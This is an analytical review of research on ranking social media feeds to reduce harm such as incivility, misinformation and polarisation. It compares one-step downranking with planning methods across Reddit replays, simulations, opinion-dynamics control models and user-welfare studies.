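For the second test, Tabibian and colleagues used comments from Reddit's Politics forum, posted between 2007 and 2015. They kept threads with more than 10 and fewer than 60 comments, which left 3,173 threads and 68,016 comments. They trained on 1,973 threads, tested on the other 1,200, and repeated this for three random splits. Each new comment counted as one time step, and at each step the model ranked the latest five comments.

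Reddit's own ranking algorithm wasn't available, so the experiment used newest first as the original order. Utility again measured agreement with that order. The original model scored only 0.689, because the Plackett-Luce version of "newest first" is random and puts about one pair of comments in six in the wrong order.

Under the original model, the top comment's harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for incivility and 0.038 for unreliability. These averages are low because comments with high harm scores were rare. In both cases the trained model achieved a better trade-off between harm and utility than the greedy rule did.

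In the preprint, Tabibian and colleagues report reductions in harm of up to 30% with little loss of utility, but they used a different set-up. They ranked ten comments at a time, added up the harm scores of the top six, and measured utility by how recent the top comment was. They compared the new model only with the original one, so the 30% figure doesn't show whether it beat downranking. In the unreliability test, utility was even higher when the new model moved further from the original, which they took as a sign that the original was not optimal for its own goal.

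Both harm scores were crude. For incivility, a program called Pattern rated how negative a comment's words were, and the rating counted if the comment was phrased as a statement or a command. The comment "i blame the evil KOCH BROTHERS!" scored 1.0, the maximum. "Crap? Or pap. Take your pick." scored 0.8, while an obscene comment telling someone to die scored only 0.4.

A comment's unreliability score depended on the websites it linked to. Tabibian and colleagues collected PolitiFact and Snopes verdicts on 17,804 web addresses from 4,540 sites, and averaged the verdicts for each site. The public broadcaster's site, pbs.org, scored 0.26, and breitbart.com scored 0.56. Fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful stories, so these averages may make a site look less reliable than it is. A comment with no links scored zero, even if it was false.

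### A replay has no future to plan for

The main limit of the Reddit test is that it replayed recorded threads, so the same people posted the same comments next, whatever order the model produced. Tabibian and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings could affect utility and cost but not the user dynamics.

In terms of the recursion in the previous section, the next table X′ no longer depends on the ranking y. The future part of V is then the same for every ranking and cancels out, which leaves

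p*(y | X) ∝ p₀(y | X) × exp(−c(X, y)/λ)

This is one-step re-ranking, so training on whole threads becomes training on many separate rankings, and the best planner can do no better than a rule that ignores the future. The trained model's advantage over the greedy rule must therefore come from something other than planning. It may again come from the choice of weights, since the greedy rule's weight on recency was fixed at 1. The trained model could raise that weight, make its rankings less random, and use the utility it gained to push uncivil comments further down.

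### Was the estimate conservative?

Tabibian and colleagues reply that a replay probably understates the benefit. Their preprint cites evidence that people are more likely to post uncivil comments after seeing uncivil ones, so hiding one such comment could prevent others.

*Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) measured how a post's position affects commenting in the same Reddit community. It used moments when two posts with nearly equal ranking scores swapped places because one had just overtaken the other. Moving from second place to first brought a post 43.6% more comments in the following period, and the effect was smaller further down the ranking. The study covers whole posts rather than comments within a thread, but it shows that ranking changes what users do next. The effect at the top is also far larger than the effect of less than 1% on viral posts in the simulation.

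It is less clear whether such changes lead to more civility. On Facebook, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that deleting rule-breaking comments reduced later rule-breaking in threads with 20 or fewer comments, even among other participants. In longer threads, the effect was not statistically significant. The median thread in the Reddit test had 17 comments, so a similar benefit is plausible there. But hiding comments instead of deleting them had only small and statistically insignificant effects, and downranking is milder than hiding. The reply is reasonable for interventions that remove a comment from the conversation, but it has little support when the comment only moves down a few places.

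Even if the reply is right, a live test could show a larger benefit from both methods without a wider gap between them, because downranking would also prevent some of the later insults.

### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Simulated users, unlike recorded ones, can react to a ranking. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 rule-based users for 600 steps under five recommendation methods. They counted a user as "infected" after that user engaged with fake content. The average infection rate was 0.476 when the system recommended popular items, 0.405 when it recommended items at random, and 0.263 when it matched items to users' interests.

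This simulation includes the feedback loop missing from the Reddit test, but its assumptions partly determine the result. Fake news starts with an engagement of 1.5, against 1.0 for real news, so a method that rewards engagement was bound to favour fake news. The designers also set the proportions of bots, influencers and misinformation from their own impressions of social media.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, simulated users with language models fine-tuned on real Twitter activity. In one experiment, 20% of the users started by posting the same piece of misinformation, and the system learned how much to limit the exposure of each user's posts. In another, it adjusted recommendations so that people with opposing views would interact more without becoming more toxic. The system learned with a contextual bandit, a method that repeatedly chooses among options and updates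 its estimate of each one's immediate reward. The table compares it with two simpler bandits.

| Method | Misinformation ratio | Interactions across opposing views | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive policy | 40% | 4% | 0.056 |
| Epsilon-greedy bandit | 26% | 14% | 0.043 |
| UCB bandit | 30% | 50% | 0.063 |
| PolicySim | 24% | 56% | 0.039 |

In the misinformation experiment, most of the improvement came from having any adaptive policy, since the simplest bandit reached 26%. None of these methods plans ahead in the sense used here. The bandit's reward for limiting misinformation is based on whether a user's misinformed status changes from one round to the next, and it doesn't include a choice's effects several rounds later. The experiment also used only one false message, so a difference of two percentage points is weak evidence that PolicySim beats the simpler method.

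Li and Gao used their reconstruction of X's 2023 algorithm to find out which part of it helps low-credibility sources. They simulated the spread of 2,500 tweets linking to low-credibility sites and 2,500 linking to high-credibility ones, 100 times for each scoring rule. In a separate check of the simulator against real tweets, the low-credibility group received 22.1% of simulated exposure, close to its 20.6% share of actual views.

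As described earlier, Li and Gao blame the practice of adding predicted reactions together. Of 2,083 alternative sets of weights, 74.3% shifted exposure towards low-credibility tweets. A gate that lowered a tweet's score when the model predicted few replies and quotes worked better. At its stricter settings, it cut the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8% in relative terms. But among 400 tweets whose claims a language model rated, the gate moved misleading tweets down slightly less than the others. The gate responds to a pattern of engagement that is more common among unreliable sources but is a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true.

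The gate is a one-step rule, and the simulation measures only its immediate effect. A single score sets each tweet's exposure, and neither that score nor users' features change in response to the engagement the tweet then attracts. The study therefore provides no evidence about planning, though its downranking rule takes little compute and is a baseline that a planner would have to beat.

### How far to trust simulated users

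Planning matters more when a post's position strongly affects later engagement, and estimates of this effect vary widely between simulators. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave feeds of 40 real tweets to 13,835 users simulated by language models. News made up 1.1% of their reactions in the ordinary feed, 7.6% when the researchers inserted two news posts at random positions, and 40.8% when those two posts came first and third.

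Moving the same number of posts to the top thus produced about seven times as many reactions to news. This is far more than the 43.6% increase that Moehring found among real users for a move from second place to first, though the studies measure different things. Li and colleagues checked their results against a human experiment only for inserting news, where the direction and relative size of the effect agreed. They did not check the effect of position, the largest in the study. Their simulated users also process the entire feed at once, while a person may stop scrolling after a few posts.

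Another weak point is that language models have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour, which *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) lists among the known limits of using them to simulate users. If simulated users are too polite to answer an insult with another, a simulation will underestimate the benefit of ranking the first insult lower.

Validation often misses such errors. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) criticises studies that rely on human judgements of plausibility or on aggregate statistics, since neither shows whether a model reproduces individual behaviour. In PolicySim, simulated users chose the same action as real users 65.6% of the time with fine-tuning and 60.6% without it. These errors could accumulate over many rounds, because each wrong reaction changes what other users see. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents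 to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, argue that researchers should measure realism in the setting where they fitted the simulated users. For consequential ranking, this would mean checking how simulated users respond when an item's position changes, and how those responses develop over later rankings.

Simulations are still useful for comparing designs under the same assumptions and for rejecting designs that fail even when those assumptions favour them. They could also compare a planner with a well-tuned one-step rule, which the Reddit test could not do, while varying the effect of position across the range found in real feeds. *PACIFIER* (Liao, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) compared long-horizon planning with greedy choice and found improvements of up to 37.69%, but it modelled users with opinion equations and chose which users to moderate, not how to rank posts.

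## What happens when the ranking changes the users themselves?

So far, the user dynamics have described only changes to posts. A rumour gained shares, but its readers' tastes and opinions stayed the same. If a feed also changes people's tastes or opinions, the state has to include them. Some harm penalties then have no effect unless the ranking model takes future states into account.

### Click, or look elsewhere

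Researchers at Cornell, Northeastern University and Meta studied changing tastes in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024). Their model repeats three steps:

1. The platform shows a user up to k items. None is harmful, because the model assumes a perfect filter.
2. The user clicks one of them, or ignores them all and looks elsewhere, where harmful items exist.
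3. The user's taste moves a little towards whatever they chose.

A list of numbers u describes the user's taste, and a similar list v describes each item. An item's score is exp(v·u), where v·u is the sum of the products of matching numbers. If the items on show have a total score of S, the user clicks one of them with probability S/(S + c), where a larger constant c makes clicks rarer. Otherwise, the user looks elsewhere and picks from all existing items, with probabilities proportional to their scores.

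The platform maximises

P(click) − λ × P(harm)

where harm means that the user picks a harmful item. This λ works the opposite way to the trade-off weight in the consequential ranking model, since a large value here puts more weight on avoiding harm.

### Why the penalty changes nothing when tastes are fixed

According to Theorem 1 of the paper, if users' tastes never change, showing them the k highest-scoring items is optimal for every λ. A platform that cares a great deal about harm should therefore show these users the same items as one that cares only about clicks.

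The proof for a fixed number of items is short. Let p be the probability of a click and h the probability that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful. The probability of harm is (1 − p)h, so the objective is

p − λ(1 − p)h = (1 + λh)p − λh

If users' tastes are fixed, the platform cannot change h, so the objective rises with p for any value of λ. The highest-scoring items give the highest p. In this model, every click keeps a user away from harmful material.

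The result depends heavily on the assumption of a perfect filter. Feeds on real platforms contain some harmful posts, and a penalty would move these down even if users' tastes were fixed, as ordinary downranking does. Theorem 1 covers only the harm that remains after perfect filtering, so it doesn't show that downranking is useless.

### What changes when tastes move

In the full model, a user's next taste is a weighted average of their inherent taste, their current taste and the item they have just chosen. This lets the platform influence h, because what people click today affects what they later look for elsewhere. Chee and colleagues measure clicks and harm only after tastes have settled, so they don't count harm that occurs while tastes are still changing.

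Suppose a service can recommend either a crime documentary or a cooking programme, while a violent video exists elsewhere. The documentary and the violent video both have coordinates (2, 0), and the cooking programme has (0, 2). A user's inherent taste is (0.55, 0.5), c is 5, and inherent taste and the latest choice have equal weight. The model then gives these results:

| | Always the documentary | Always the cooking programme |
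|---|---|---|
| Clicks, taste fixed | 38% | 35% |
| Harm, taste fixed | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| Clicks, once taste has settled | 71% | 67% |
| Harm, once taste has settled | 13.5% | 5.0% |

If the user's taste is fixed, the documentary is better on both counts, as Theorem 1 implies. If taste can change, watching the documentary makes the user like things that resemble the violent video. The cooking programme then gets slightly fewer clicks but leads to less than half the harm, and is better for any λ above about 0.5.

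Alternating optimisation is one natural way to look for the best recommendations. It finds the best items for the user's present taste, works out where that taste will settle, and repeats with the new taste. The step that chooses items holds taste fixed, so by Theorem 1 it ignores λ. In the example, it picks the documentary, the user comes to prefer documentaries, and it picks the documentary again.

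By Theorem 3, this method can score arbitrarily badly on the objective, which has no lower limit, although the probability of harm cannot exceed 1. With λ at 100, the objective in the example is −12.8 for the documentary and −4.3 for the cooking programme, and the gap grows in proportion to λ.

### Following the effect through the user's taste

Chee and colleagues instead adjust the recommendation probabilities gradually, using a gradient with two parts:

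change in objective = direct effect with taste held fixed + effect of the resulting change in taste

The second part is harder to calculate, because there is no formula for where tastes settle. The settled taste ū satisfies ū = F(π, ū), where π stands for the recommendation probabilities and F gives the taste that a user's choices would produce. A small change in π first moves the taste directly. The new taste changes what the user chooses, which moves the taste again, and each round is smaller than the last if the process is stable. Adding up all the rounds gives

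dū/dπ = (I − ∂F/∂u)⁻¹ × ∂F/∂π

where I is the identity matrix. A computer can therefore find the total effect by solving one set of linear equations, without simulating every round.

The method can still stop at a poor solution. In the example above, a search that began with "always the documentary" would stay there at any λ, because occasionally showing the cooking programme to a committed documentary viewer mostly wastes a recommendation. The benefit appears only after a large switch. Chee and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

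Theorem 2, which guarantees that tastes settle at a single point, is also narrower than the paper suggests. The paper argues that rescaling the numbers can always satisfy the theorem's condition, but the condition limits the product of the lengths of u and v, which rescaling doesn't change. With the experiment's settings, the condition as printed would require all scores to be within about a tenth of a percent of each other, so users would hardly prefer any item to another. Tastes did settle in every simulated case, so the method may work well beyond the conditions covered by the proof.

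### The test on film ratings

Chee and colleagues built simulated users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. For each of five genres, they took the 100 most-rated films and 100 users. They treated a film as harmful if the website IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. The platform recommended one film at a time, and λ was 100. The results for science fiction were:

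| Method | Objective | Clicks | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | −2.9 | 81% | 3.7% |
| Best film for the user's inherent taste | −4.6 | 75% | 5.4% |
| Alternating optimisation | −4.8 | 74% | 5.5% |
| Random film | −12.5 | 39% | 12.9% |

The paper's figure of "up to 77% better" compares the first and last rows, so it is the improvement over picking films at random. The improvement over the better of the two middle methods was 37% for science fiction, 25% for action, 19% for comedy and 9% for adventure. For fantasy it was 0.2%, and alternating optimisation got slightly more clicks.

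The second row is a one-step rule, so comparing against it tests whether looking ahead helps, and it usually did. But the conditions were ideal, because the gradient method had the exact equations that governed the simulated users. Real ratings supplied only the users' starting tastes.

The experiment also did not test a simpler alternative. Chee and colleagues observe that their method favoured films resembling the average harmless film. A platform could include that resemblance directly in each film's score and tune its weight by trial and error. This would be one-step re-ranking, and nobody knows how much of the 37% it would recover.

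### From tastes to opinions

Models of polarisation use the same loop with opinions in place of tastes. An early version appears in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018), which follows one reader of a news aggregator. The reader's opinion o lies between −1 and 1, and every article takes one side, p = −1 or p = +1. After each headline, the opinion becomes

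α × (initial opinion) + β × o + γ × p

where the three weights add up to 1. The reader clicks with probability ½ + ½ × o × p, so agreement attracts clicks. The aggregator shows whichever side has had the higher click rate so far, except for a small proportion ε of the time, when it shows the other side.

With weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15 and ε at 5%, the formulas of Rossi and colleagues give two possible outcomes for a reader whose opinion starts at 0.30. If the aggregator settles on positive articles, the reader's opinion averages 0.60 in the long run and the click rate is 77%. If a few early clicks lead it to settle on negative articles, the opinion averages −0.30 and the click rate is about 64%. If it instead chooses between positive and negative articles at random, the opinion averages 0.15 and the click rate is 50%.

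In this model, clicks and extremity rise together, even though the aggregator only counts clicks and isn't designed to make anyone extreme. More randomness makes opinions milder but reduces clicks. A system that planned ahead to maximise clicks could shift opinions as a way to get more clicks, a danger discussed in a later section.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, reduce the opinion equation to its simplest form:

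new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × recommendation

They represent opinions as numbers from 0 to 1. Users above 0.5 see content at 1, and everyone else sees content at 0. Two groups that start on either side of the midpoint then drift to opposite ends. As in the earlier model, random content slows the drift but reduces engagement. They expect a better trade-off from ranking that selects items that express a different view but suit the user in other ways.

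### Putting polarisation into the cost

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, offers a more precise method than randomness. It includes polarisation in the quantity the system minimises and calculates the best response to each state. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) applies this method to a network of users with opinions on several related topics. Each opinion moves towards those of the user's contacts, the user's inner belief and the recommendation, and opinions on related topics also influence each other.

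For one user with opinion x and recommendation r, the main terms of the cost are:

- engagement, −w₁ × x × r, which rewards recommendations that match the opinion;
- polarisation, w₂ × x², which penalises extreme opinions;
- mismatch, w₃ × (r − x)², which penalises recommendations far from the present opinion.

Further terms penalise drift from where opinions would settle without recommendations, strong recommendations, and differences between what neighbours see.

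The polarisation term measures how extreme opinions are, which is different from affective polarisation. The term would be low for a community in which everyone mildly agrees, but also for two camps with mild opinions who detest each other.

Too large a reward for engagement makes the problem go wrong. For any opinion x, one can work out the recommendation with the lowest immediate cost. If opinions would otherwise settle at zero, that lowest cost is x² multiplied by

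w₂ + w₃ + w₄ − (w₁/2 + w₃)² / (w₅ + w₃)

where w₄ is the weight on drift and w₅ the weight on strong recommendations. If this number is negative, the platform's cost keeps falling as opinions become more extreme, despite the penalty on polarisation. Mariano and Frasca show that the optimal policy may then let opinions grow without limit, or that there may be no optimal policy because every policy has a better one. Real opinions can't grow without limit, so the first result is best read as a warning that the objective rewards extremity.

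The condition is easy to check in advance. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) studies the well-behaved case with 20 simulated users in four communities. Its weights are 0.6 for engagement, 0.4 for polarisation, 0.8 for mismatch, 1 for drift and 1.5 for strong recommendations, so the number above is about 1.7. The engagement weight could rise to about 2.9 before that number reached zero.

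The best controller in that simulation uses the opinions of the whole network to choose each user's recommendations, so the paper also designs controllers that use less information but perform less well. All of them require the platform to know how people influence each other and to be able to recommend content at any point on the scale. A real platform has to infer opinions from clicks alone, and can only rank posts that people have written.

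### Two users over four steps

In a small example, Ana's opinion starts at 0.2 and Ben's at −0.2. Each recommendation r moves a user's opinion x a quarter of the way towards r. The loss at each step is −2xr + 4x² + (r − x)², and the final opinion adds another 4x².

A one-step rule chooses the recommendation with the lowest cost now. The user's present opinion x is already fixed, so the polarisation term 4x² is the same for every choice. The rule therefore picks r = 2x, content twice as extreme as the user, and would do so even if the weight on polarisation were 4,000 instead of 4. Theorem 1 fails to penalise harm because its penalty also applies to something the present choice cannot change.

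A planner accounts for how each recommendation will affect the user's opinion. Working backwards from the last step, as in the consequential ranking model, gives the figures below for Ana. Ben's are the same with the opposite sign.

| Step | One-step: content shown | One-step: opinion afterwards | Planning: content shown | Planning: opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
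| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The gap between Ana and Ben starts at 0.40. It grows to 0.98 under the one-step rule and shrinks to 0.24 under planning. The total cost for both users is 2.61 under the one-step rule and 0.81 under planning.

However, a much simpler rule does almost as well. If the platform always shows content 0.35 times as extreme as the user's opinion, the total cost is 0.83. The platform would have to find this number by trial and error, watching opinions over time, but it would not need a model of how they change. Both this rule and planning lose more than 90% of the engagement that the one-step rule gets, because polarisation has such a large weight in this example.

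Planning would matter more if content changed some users more easily than others, just as it matters more when some rumours spread further than others.

### A controller for misinformation

*Learning to Control Misinformation* (Pagan, Philippou and De Pasquale, 2025) applies the same approach to false news and reports a reduction of up to 76%. The state in its model is each user's emotional intensity, from 0 (calm or positive) to 1 (highly emotional), which moves towards the intensity of what the system recommends. The system minimises an objective with one term for the distance between users and the recommendation, which represents lost engagement, and another, weighted by ρ, that penalises emotional content.

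The solution to the one-step version gives everyone content with an intensity equal to the users' average divided by 1 + ρ. At ρ = 2.5, that is less than a third of the average.

The content was 2,000 true and 2,000 false statements from LIAR2, a collection of statements labelled by accuracy. A language model rated how emotional each statement was, and false statements averaged 0.537, compared with 0.379 for true ones. In a network of 100 simulated users, the proportion of recommended statements that were false fell by 76% when ρ rose from 0 to about 2.5.

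Several assumptions lie behind this figure:

- The controller never checks whether a statement is true. It lowers emotional content, so it would also lower a true report of a massacre and leave a calmly worded lie in place. The reduction became slightly smaller when ρ exceeded 3, and Pagan and colleagues think the likely cause is false statements in neutral language.
- The simulated users started out highly emotional, with an average of about 0.78. A system that matched their mood was bound to choose emotional statements, which were more often false, so the baseline was unusually easy to improve on.
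- The cost included a penalty for novelty, but the simulations set its rate of decay to zero. Old and new statements therefore had the same penalty, and the results say nothing about novelty.

In a second network, with six users including one stubborn extremist, the reduction was about 70%.

Pagan and colleagues also tested a planner that looked 50 steps ahead. It performed almost the same as the one-step rule, so they concluded that the simpler rule was sufficient. This fits the earlier examples, because their penalty applies to the content shown, which the platform chooses directly, and a one-step rule already accounts for it. Planning helps more when the penalty applies to how users themselves change.

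### Does opposing content attract or repel?

All these models assume attraction, meaning that people move towards what they see or choose. Rossi and colleagues defend this by citing experiments in which people's opinions were closer together after a discussion than before it, but a discussion is different from scrolling past a headline. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) notes that other opinion models include a backfire effect, in which opposing content pushes people further away. Mariano and Frasca themselves cite a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*.

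We can test how much this matters by changing one assumption in Rossi and colleagues' model. The table gives the long-run average opinion of the reader who started at 0.30, assuming that the aggregator in the personalised feed settles on the reader's own side.

| Effect of opposing articles | Personalised feed (5% opposing) | Random feed (50% opposing) |
|---|---|---|
| They attract | 0.60 | 0.15 |
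| They have no effect | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| They repel | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If opposing articles repel readers as strongly as agreeable ones attract them, mixing the two in a feed loses clicks without making readers' views more moderate. Most of the benefit disappears even if readers just ignore the opposing articles.

The three assumptions predict nearly the same opinion under a personalised feed, so a platform could not tell from that feed's logs which one is correct. Their predictions differ strongly only for a mixed feed, which is the intervention under consideration. The platform would therefore have to show opposing content to randomly chosen users and measure their opinions afterwards.

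The models also assume that people engage with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues concede that people sometimes engage with content because it offends or enrages them, and users' habit of sharing posts about the opposing side suggests the same. If outrage drives clicks, a feed that maximises engagement would show users more opposing content. That would make them more moderate if the content draws their opinions towards it, but would drive them apart if it repels them. In the second case, adding more opposing content as a remedy would increase polarisation.

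Chee and colleagues list repulsion as an open question for their model too. Repulsion could reverse their advice, since a user who recoiled from a grim documentary might become less likely to seek out violent videos. A planner needs estimates of both the direction and the size of such effects, whereas a simple rule that downranks abusive posts depends much less on either.

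## Can long-term welfare be measured well enough to rank by it?

Every method described so far assumes that somebody has already quantified the harm a post does to welfare. To use one, a platform needs these numbers for millions of posts, often within seconds of their appearance. No data it can collect measures long-term welfare directly. Several partial measures exist, and some are good enough to improve a ranking, but each leaves out something important.

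### Why more engagement can mean less welfare

Platforms have more data on engagement than on anything else. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that this data can mislead even a platform that only wants to make its users happy, because people sometimes spend time on things they don't value. They compare the platform to a host whose guest has absent-mindedly finished a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl when the guest would rather it disappeared, though refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right.

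Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current post. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. A post is worth v on average to system 2, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each post, there is a probability q that system 2 wants to continue. Otherwise, it gains nothing from further posts. But each post has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user continues even if system 2 wants to stop.

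On an average visit, the user reads 1/(1 − q) posts before system 2 is done, and system 1 then adds another p/(1 − p). This gives

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With v = 3 and W = 1, four possible feeds compare as follows:

| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More satisfying | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
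| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 0.8 | 0.95 | 24 | −9 |

A test that counted posts viewed would rank the compulsive feed in the third row above the satisfying one. In the last row, the user would read 24 posts on each visit, but system 2 foresees this and chooses not to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why engagement can rise steadily until users suddenly quit.

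Retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, avoids some of these mistakes, but in this model it shows only that a visit is worth more than nothing. The users in the second and third rows both return, although the third-row user gets a nineteenth of the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could help a platform tell chips from salad.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, credit Anwar and Hardt with a related account that separates what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests. A recommender can exploit this gap by steering people towards options with high engagement and low satisfaction. Uğurel and Yabe also point out that knowing whether a recommendation left someone better off requires knowing what that person would have done without it. Nobody can observe this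 for an individual, so they tested their own welfare rules in a simulation.

There is some experimental evidence for the gap. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose recommendations matched to what they actually wanted than those matched to what they ideally wanted, and enjoyed them more. But they did not feel better off, thought their time was less well spent, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

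### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with users' own opinions of the tweets. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. A browser extension hid the feed while it collected the tweets. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

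The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), were more partisan (0.24) and were more likely to express hostility towards a political group (0.24). They made readers feel worse about the opposing side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). Users wanted the algorithm's tweets only marginally more overall (0.06), and its political tweets less (0.18).

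In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by these answers, scoring yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, and kept the top ten. Tweets in the new feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the algorithm's feed. Nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

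This result complicates the idea that harm comes from impulse and that reflection would prevent it. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, a feed can give people what they want on reflection and still do little to reduce polarisation.

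Milli and colleagues avoided the problem with a small change to the ranking. Users had only three possible answers when rating a tweet, so many tweets tied. Breaking ties against hostile tweets, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. By their own ratings, users were no worse off, because the change only chose between tweets they had rated equally.

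There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them. Civil posts from the other side may have been scarce in that pool, and a platform choosing from thousands might find more. The study also captured feeds at a single moment, so it doesn't show how either kind of ranking affects people over time.

### Users' values and their replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether X promotes posts that express its users' values. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the security of society. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then checked which posts from accounts a user followed were more likely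 to reach the main "For You" feed.

The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. Results differed by party and by type of engagement:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
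| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A replication found a similar gap between the parties, but the correlation for amplified values was slightly positive for Republicans (0.037) and still negative for Democrats (−0.199).

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's 2023 weights strongly favoured them. If users reply to argue, the algorithm learns to show them more posts to argue with. This explanation conflicts with Li and Gao's reading of replies as a sign of thought, and suggests that the same type of engagement can mean different things for different people.

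The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They acknowledge that the mechanism still needs a causal test. X has also changed its algorithm since 2024. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirms that predicted replies had been the largest source of ragebait. According to Bier, X then multiplied the weight on replies to friends' posts by 15, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. If that is right, X made a large improvement by changing a weight, without any measure of welfare or any planning.

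### What practitioners learned about retention

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop whose 18 participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more users than showing the newest posts first, and that adding other signals can keep still more. Of these signals, quality scores and surveys about individual posts had the best support.

Participants also thought that effortful engagement, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, predicted retention better than passive engagement. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term.

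Many participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially on politics and health. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to the limits of what Facebook allows, the more people engage with it, even when they later say they dislike it. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

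The relationship between engagement and quality is hard to measure, because platforms mostly have data on posts that their ranking has already selected. Suppose a feed shows only posts whose engagement and quality scores add up to at least 10. A visible post that scores 2 for engagement must then score at least 8 for quality. The two scores would look negatively correlated among visible posts even if they were unrelated among posts in general. Participants still felt they had enough evidence of a real conflict.

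Their agreement gives platforms a commercial reason to include some measures of quality, but retention is a poor objective for a ranking model. Only large, long experiments can show how a weight affects retention, so a company can test very few combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but biased, because users who see different posts also differ in other ways. Much of the workshop's evidence remains private, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using surveys in ranking improves retention.

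### Scores for individual posts

**Classifiers** can score every post as soon as it appears. A toxicity classifier estimates how abusive the wording is, and a misinformation classifier estimates whether the content is false or resembles false content. Both can learn from human-labelled posts, so they repeat the labellers' mistakes. They also miss context. Cunningham and colleagues note that the experience of harassment depends partly on the relationship between the two people, which the words alone may not reveal. Writers can often lower a toxicity score by rephrasing an insult. A later section covers further problems with misinformation labels.

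**Ratings of sources** ask experts or paid raters to judge a publisher instead of each article. One rating then covers thousands of posts, but it is wrong whenever a reliable site makes a mistake or an unreliable one gets something right. It also doesn't cover posts without links. People can avoid a bad rating by copying an article's text into a post or moving it to a new site. Copying is already common. In 2019, Facebook found that people mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular American identity-based pages and groups, largely by reposting other people's material.

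**Surveys about posts** ask users, for example, whether a post was worth their time or whether they want more like it. Only a small, usually random, sample of users sees such a question, so surveys are harder to game than reports and blocks, which some people use against rivals. But the platform must then predict how most users would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were doing so, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) found that the use of surveys in recommendation was far from widespread.

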